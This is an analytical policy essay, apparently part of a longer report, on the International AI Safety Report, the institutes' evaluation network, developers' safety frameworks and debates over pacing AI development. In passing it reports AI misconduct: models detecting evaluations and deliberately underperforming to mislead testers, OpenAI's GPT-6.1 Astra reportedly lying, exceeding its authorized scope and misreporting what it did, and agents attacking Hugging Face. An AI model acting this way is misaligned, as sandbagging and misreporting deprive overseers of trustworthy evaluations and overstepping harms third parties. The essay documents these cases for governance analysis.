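Governments asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. They wanted a shared account of general-purpose AI, or AI that can perform many kinds of tasks. British ministers appointed Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a Turing Award winner, as chair. In February 2024 the UK government published guiding principles inspired by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The writers must explain where and why experts disagree, and may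 record dissenting views.

Governments nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback on drafts. The writers decide what to do with it, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make no specific policy recommendations in the second edition. They come close when they write that layering safeguards makes risk management more robust, but they leave governments to decide what the law should require.

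This rule helps people with opposing views work on one text. The report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent skeptic of such warnings.

UK AISI provides the report's secretariat. *International Resource* (2025), a notice from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a £720,000 contract with Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio founded. The contract pays Mila to hire the writers and production staff for the second edition. An earlier contract with Mila, listed on the government's Find a Tender site, was worth £200,000.

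### From the first edition to the second

An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed on January 29, 2025, nine days into Trump's second term, so nearly all the work on it took place under Biden. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that its 96 experts still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

Bengio then concluded that the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. His team released a short update on capabilities and risks in October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) and another on safeguards in November (Bengio 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). In the second update, Bengio reported better techniques for training and monitoring models but wrote that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevented harm.

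The February 2026 edition has more than 100 contributors and a narrower scope. It covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition included. The American and British testing institutes had also dropped bias, but the International AI Safety Report gives a different reason, that a new United Nations panel would cover the broader subjects. The 2026 edition also kept loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, none of which appears in the American center's mission.

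### Three findings that changed

The authors' wording became firmer in the four months between the October update and the second edition.

| Subject | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | AI "can provide information about biological and chemical weapons development" |
| Cyberattacks | "AI companies report" that criminal and state-linked groups use AI | Such groups are "actively using general-purpose AI in their operations" |
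| Models that recognize tests | Models "may be able to detect when they are in an evaluation setting" | It has become "more common" for models to tell tests from real use |

The third change matters most for the measures governments rely on. In October the report cited a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories, in which models recognized a test and misled the testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. By February the behavior seemed common enough for the report to warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Bengio said that researchers who had read the models' intermediate reasoning found that the models' different behavior during tests was not accidental. He said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several worries had been purely theoretical until the past year. If a model can hide an ability from its testers, a reassuring result from CAISI or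 UK AISI is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

On biology, the October update already contained much of the evidence. In one study, models did better than 94 percent of participating experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added safeguards to new models as a precaution. The firmer wording in February is also easier to support, because it concerns providing information about a weapon rather than helping someone build one. The International AI Safety Report still describes how much the difficulty of getting materials holds people back as hard to judge. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which came out the same month as the report.

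The International AI Safety Report's wording on cybersecurity became a little too firm between October and February. The October text said that AI in a DARPA contest had found 77 percent of "synthetic" flaws, which the organizers had created for the contest. The February executive summary gives the same percentage for vulnerabilities "present in real software", which could make a reader think the AI had found most of the flaws that programmers had left by mistake. The summary also drops the attribution to AI companies, which appears elsewhere in the edition.

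Advances in AI then made some of the findings out of date. The October report described significant weaknesses in AI's ability to carry out a full cyberattack without human guidance. By July 2026, the strongest models were completing most of their attempts at the simulated network attack that British and American testers also gave to Kimi K3.

### The missing American signature

The panel for the first edition had members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations. The US Commerce Department took part. The UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* still showed Abby Warren, one of the department's lawyers, as the American nominee in July 2025, five months after Vance's speech in Paris. The October update also listed 30 countries.

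By February 2026 there were 29:

- **Europe:** Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates
- **Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

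This is the July 2025 list without the United States. The International AI Safety Report still refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true only because the EU, OECD and UN bring the total to 32.

Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond when asked why. Officials may have disliked the content, or they may have been avoiding international commitments in general, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025) describes American opposition to UN work on AI the previous autumn. That opposition fits the second explanation somewhat better.

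Governments that backed the report did little more than nominate a panel member. The International AI Safety Report states that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The report lost little expertise through the American absence. Its writers and advisers include researchers from Harvard, Stanford and MIT, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. But panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and nobody in the US government now has that job.

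### Summits without "safety" in their names

Only the first summit in the series had "safety" in its name. The word was gone by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office, although people usually notice the change at the Paris summit of February 2025. Despite the shorter name, governments at Seoul issued a statement on "AI Safety Science", and companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

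The emphasis also changed in Paris. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the final statement, according to Computer Weekly. Britain was paying for the safety report at the time, so refusing to sign is weak evidence of a government's attitude to safety.

India featured the report at its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In a foreword to the second edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities" and linked them to fair access to data and computing power.

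Switzerland will host the fifth summit on June 21 and 22, 2027, and calls it simply the Geneva AI Summit. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they wanted a name that suggested inclusivity and neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, one of which is to encourage trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety is therefore still on the program, as part of a broader subject.

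### What the network of institutes still produces

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes kept "safety" in its name for about a year. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its founding *Mission Statement* (2024), the network promised to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks of advanced AI.

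After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would coordinate it. The United States remained a member, but two months later it declined to back the safety report.

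The network now mostly writes about how to test AI. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations, which NIST posted on its website. That July, members met in Seoul and completed their first full guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and builds on an earlier NIST document, so American work is still central to it.

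The guidance covers four tasks: choosing what to measure, making results comparable, getting a model to perform as well as it can, and keeping proper records. These technical choices affect what governments learn. If a British tester gives a model ten attempts at a hacking task and a Japanese tester gives it one, the British result may look more alarming even though the model is the same. With shared settings, a difference in scores is more likely to reflect a difference between models.

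Members also publish their own papers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should disclose as much as possible but withhold details such as test questions on weapons or methods for getting around safeguards. France's institute advises testers with little time or money to start by asking what decision their results could change. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole product instead of only the model inside it. The network plans to work on AI agents next.

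Nine of the ten members also took part in a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department does not name the United States among the nine.

The network now describes its work in terms of trust and adoption, and its guidance would be useful to both a bank choosing a chatbot and a government worried about biological weapons. The network's value for safety therefore depends on what its members choose to test.

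### Signs of influence

The report makes no recommendations that legislators could adopt, so its influence on laws and company policies is hard to trace. An idea that legislators share with it may have come from the research it summarizes. Some ideas probably spread through the people involved. For example, Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote California's expert report, is in the 2026 writing group.

The report's influence is easiest to see at the United Nations, where Bengio co-chairs a 40-member scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. A central idea of the report is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk choosing bad rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait for proof. The UN panel raised the second risk in its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN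 scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But because Bengio leads both groups, the similarity is weak evidence that the report has persuaded anyone new.

Company safety frameworks are even weaker evidence. The second edition reports that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, but companies had promised these frameworks at the Seoul summit, before the first full edition came out.

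### Continuity, or a report too weak to oppose

The report is arguably the clearest case of continuity among the measures of 2023 and 2024. It has kept its chair, mandate and secretariat, and now has more contributors and a larger contract. It still covers all three dangers in Biden's order, including loss of control. Anyone can check its sources, and the October update marks references that came from AI companies. Outsiders can't check CAISI's tests of American models in the same way because those tests are unpublished.

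A less flattering explanation is that the report survived because it binds no one. A government can nominate a panel member without changing its rules, and no company has to spend money because of the findings. That probably helped keep 29 countries with very different policies, including China, on one panel.

But the report's harmlessness to American companies does not explain why the United States withdrew its support, because the report was just as harmless to them in 2026 as in 2025. I think the report survived mainly because it did not need American support. Britain pays for it, UK AISI runs the secretariat and Bengio's team does the writing. This dependence on Britain makes the report less secure than its record suggests, because British ministers could end it by not renewing a contract.

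### Plans for a third edition

The contract with Mila was due to end on March 31, 2026. As of early December, there was no sign that a third edition or a contract to produce one had been publicly announced. For the second edition, DSIT expected work under the contract to begin on June 3, 2025, eight months before publication. On the same schedule, work on an edition for the Geneva summit would have had to start by late October 2026. The team may be working under an unannounced arrangement, but the Swiss government's August description of the summit does not mention the report.

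The UN panel has firmer plans. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila. If Britain let its own report lapse, the UN panel would be the obvious replacement. But the panel covers seven broad fields, including culture, education and human rights, and would have less room for the most severe risks. It would also be unlikely to bring back the United States, which has opposed the UN's role in AI more openly than it opposed Bengio's report.

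## Developers' safety frameworks under competitive pressure

Developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading companies added tests and reports to their frameworks. They also made some of their most demanding promises depend on what rivals do, a change that began before Trump returned to office.

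### How one threshold works

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has since revised it eight times, including five times in 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that might sabotage work people trust them with. The fourth, on automated research, is the most useful example because Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had crossed that threshold.

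A model has the dangerous ability if it can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of a large, first-rate research team. Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research. A model that speeds up AI research could lead to all the other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them, even though it hurts nobody directly.

The threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five). It is also reached if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Double the rate means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a model's effective scale grows 9 times (3 × 3) in that year. At double the rate, it would grow 81 times (9 × 9).

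Anthropic has no fixed test for whether a model has passed a threshold, and writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show this. On November 5, 2026, the research group METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

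Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to five measures, none of which requires it to stop training: researching much stronger security, keeping full logs of its critical AI development work, systematically checking its models' behavior, improving the attacks it runs internally to test its safeguards, and publishing a Risk Report that at least one outside expert reviews.

Anthropic separately recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry. It thinks a developer should make a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. The company does not promise to meet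 this standard if other developers do not.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original, stricter policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe.

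In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception with a footnote in version 2.0, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Biden was still president, so the new administration's policy can't explain that change.

In May 2025, Anthropic made one requirement of its safety framework easier to meet, then accepted real burdens to comply with the framework. Version 2.2, effective May 14, narrowed the security standard for the next level of models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard, with new filters against help with biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed these protections.

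Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of ability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks everyone should do. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

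Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. The company therefore promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise before it had to make that choice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals.

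Those goals now appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic publicly grades itself against it. One goal was to build an internal method of breaking its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The work is useful and the target can be checked, but missing such a goal would embarrass Anthropic somewhat, whereas the old policy was supposed to stop training if a required safeguard was missing.

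### The other developers

| Company | Versions compared | Main changes | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 to July 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; added Risk Reports and dated goals | Follows stricter industry-wide standards if confident that rivals do |
| OpenAI | December 2023 and April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion; began tracking AI self-improvement | May loosen requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
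| Google DeepMind | May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025 | Added deceptive models, then harmful manipulation and large-scale internal use | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols |

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated models from low to critical risk in four areas. The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The April 2025 version has two levels. Models with "high" capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and those with "critical" capability also need them during development.

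That version also introduced the clause on rivals. OpenAI says that before using the clause, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause starts with a requirement that the company may relax if a competitor behaves badly. Since February 2026, Anthropic's has started with a lower requirement, which the company raises if competitors behave well. Outsiders can police OpenAI's clause more easily, because OpenAI has to announce that it is making an exception, while Anthropic can stay at the lower level without announcing anything.

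In its February 2025 framework, Meta commits to stop developing a model with critical risk, but the test is whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model could therefore pass because a competitor already sells something just as dangerous. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a full framework and published one that August. Its numerical thresholds are unusually specific, but some are lenient. For example, xAI can release a model if it lies less than half the time on one test of honesty.

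### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has turned parts of these frameworks into legal expectations. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, define in advance what risk they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. They have to consider the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Three months before the Code was published, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, a risk closely related to harmful manipulation.

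Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, although the act still applies to Meta. The act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to fine these developers was due to begin only in August 2026, so there has been little time for enforcement.

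European law may matter most for the clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when rivals lack comparable ones. In California, a company that invokes such a clause is arguably still following its published framework. The EU AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk makes no exception for competitors' conduct, so the company would have to justify the same decision separately to EU regulators.

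### Scores and broken promises

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost no company gave a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a capability that would lead it to pause development.

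This method grades only documents, so a company could score well without following what it wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 also considers conduct. A panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D on preparing for existential risks. The grades depend on the graders' views, and the institute has campaigned for halting the most advanced AI development, but the low marks are consistent with the other study's results.

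Both assessments came out before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. That revision is also hard to reconcile with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it signed in Seoul in 2024. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they did not make this conditional on what rivals did.

Compliance with the simpler Seoul promises is mixed. All twenty signatories were supposed to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and twelve had done so by the time of the Stelling study. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before publishing the model's safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its commitments, but Google maintained that it was keeping them.

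### METR and the August risk report

Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders more to challenge than a framework does. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in numbered claims, for example that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It covers both released and unreleased models and lists weaknesses in its own case, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also had its model Claude review the assessment, a questionable choice because the report concerns whether Claude can be trusted.

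In November METR criticized Anthropic's Risk Report for understating how much AI research at the company had sped up. The complaint was serious because the automated research threshold is based on the speed of research. Anthropic had also changed that threshold since its previous Risk Report. The new definition may be better, but Anthropic invites suspicion by changing the threshold and then applying it to itself.

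METR's work shows both the value and the limits of outside review. METR, an independent group, saw Anthropic's internal data and publicly disagreed with the company, and within days Anthropic declared the threshold met. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety reason, but the redactions also protect trade secrets, and readers of the redacted version can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

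### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

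*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Both evaluations concern loss of control. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized scope, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

OpenAI gave up a lot by making this decision, but it is difficult to trace the decision to a written commitment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities. Overstepping instructions and misreporting are faults of behavior, and a model could have them without passing any of the framework's thresholds. OpenAI seems to have applied a company standard that its framework did not clearly require.

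OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and another incident caused by a model known to exceed its authority would have been very hard to defend. The company also lost little by being cautious, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, although he still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

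*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives two main reasons for the pause, which are to protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment (how reliably it keeps to its intended goals). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the pause could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

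CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had held back one model from full use by its own staff. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Moving staff probably sets Anthropic back more than the delays do, because those employees would otherwise have been improving its next model.

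The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the training delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly low.

Two or three days is a fair estimate of how much the six-week delay slows AI, but slowing AI was not its main stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. The forecast doesn't measure that benefit, and outsiders can't measure it directly either.

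One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would be tempted to expose such a public statement if it were false. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company and could in principle settle the question. Amodei says they have "employee-like access" to its models.

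### Commitments or choices

OpenAI canceled a release and Anthropic delayed training, so both companies have put safety ahead of a launch at least once. But neither decision is good evidence that safety frameworks bind developers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation of models. The company set that standard itself and chose to wait until it met it. Version 3.4 of its framework would have allowed training to begin in November, even though Anthropic said that month that it had crossed the threshold for automated research.

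The pause in releases is closer to an example of a commitment taking effect. Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that are at least as robust as its first ones. But Amodei's complaint was that the classifiers fell short of what more capable models require, which is a stricter standard than the policy's written minimum.

A defender of the frameworks could reply that this is the wrong test, because without them OpenAI might not have had the evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, or a safety team with enough standing to object. That is plausible, since a framework can influence a decision without dictating it.

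Anthropic's decision was voluntary, and it could decide differently next time. Investors did not punish the company, and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. The decision would be harder for a company that has fallen behind, needs money and has a model that fails its tests while a rival sells an equivalent one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks would both let them adjust in that case.

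### Pacing and the dispute over limits

Many employees of frontier companies do not think their employers can slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 of them, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development.

Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed placing evaluators inside every company, then coordination among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic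 committed to the first step alone, and Amodei says a White House accord has since encouraged similar steps across the industry.

His November essay adds a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Two sets of forecasters have estimated the effects:

| Waiting period | AI Futures Project | Gould and Bostock |
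|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks' delay to fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks' to AI that can do nearly all office work | 37 days' delay to superintelligence |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for the AI Futures Project) | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effect is small because researchers continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Their estimate does not independently confirm the AI Futures Project's, because they used the Project's model. Both estimates are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

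Some critics take the numbers as proof that the plan is inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race faster as well as to adopt better practices. Lifland supports much of the proposed legislation but thinks that reducing risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, and therefore a deal with China.

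Another disagreement is over what to limit. Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models that reach a certain level of ability without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making safer models. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap requires no judgment about whether a model is safe, and the trouble over Anthropic's own threshold suggests that such judgments would be contested.

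OpenAI suggested a third approach on the same day as Amodei's essay. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when safeguards are adequate, as The Next Web reported. Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* words (or pieces of words) that actually come next, then

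perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The measure would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. That training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay under the limit while its model became more dangerous.

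Even with a good measure, getting competitors to agree on it would be a problem. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
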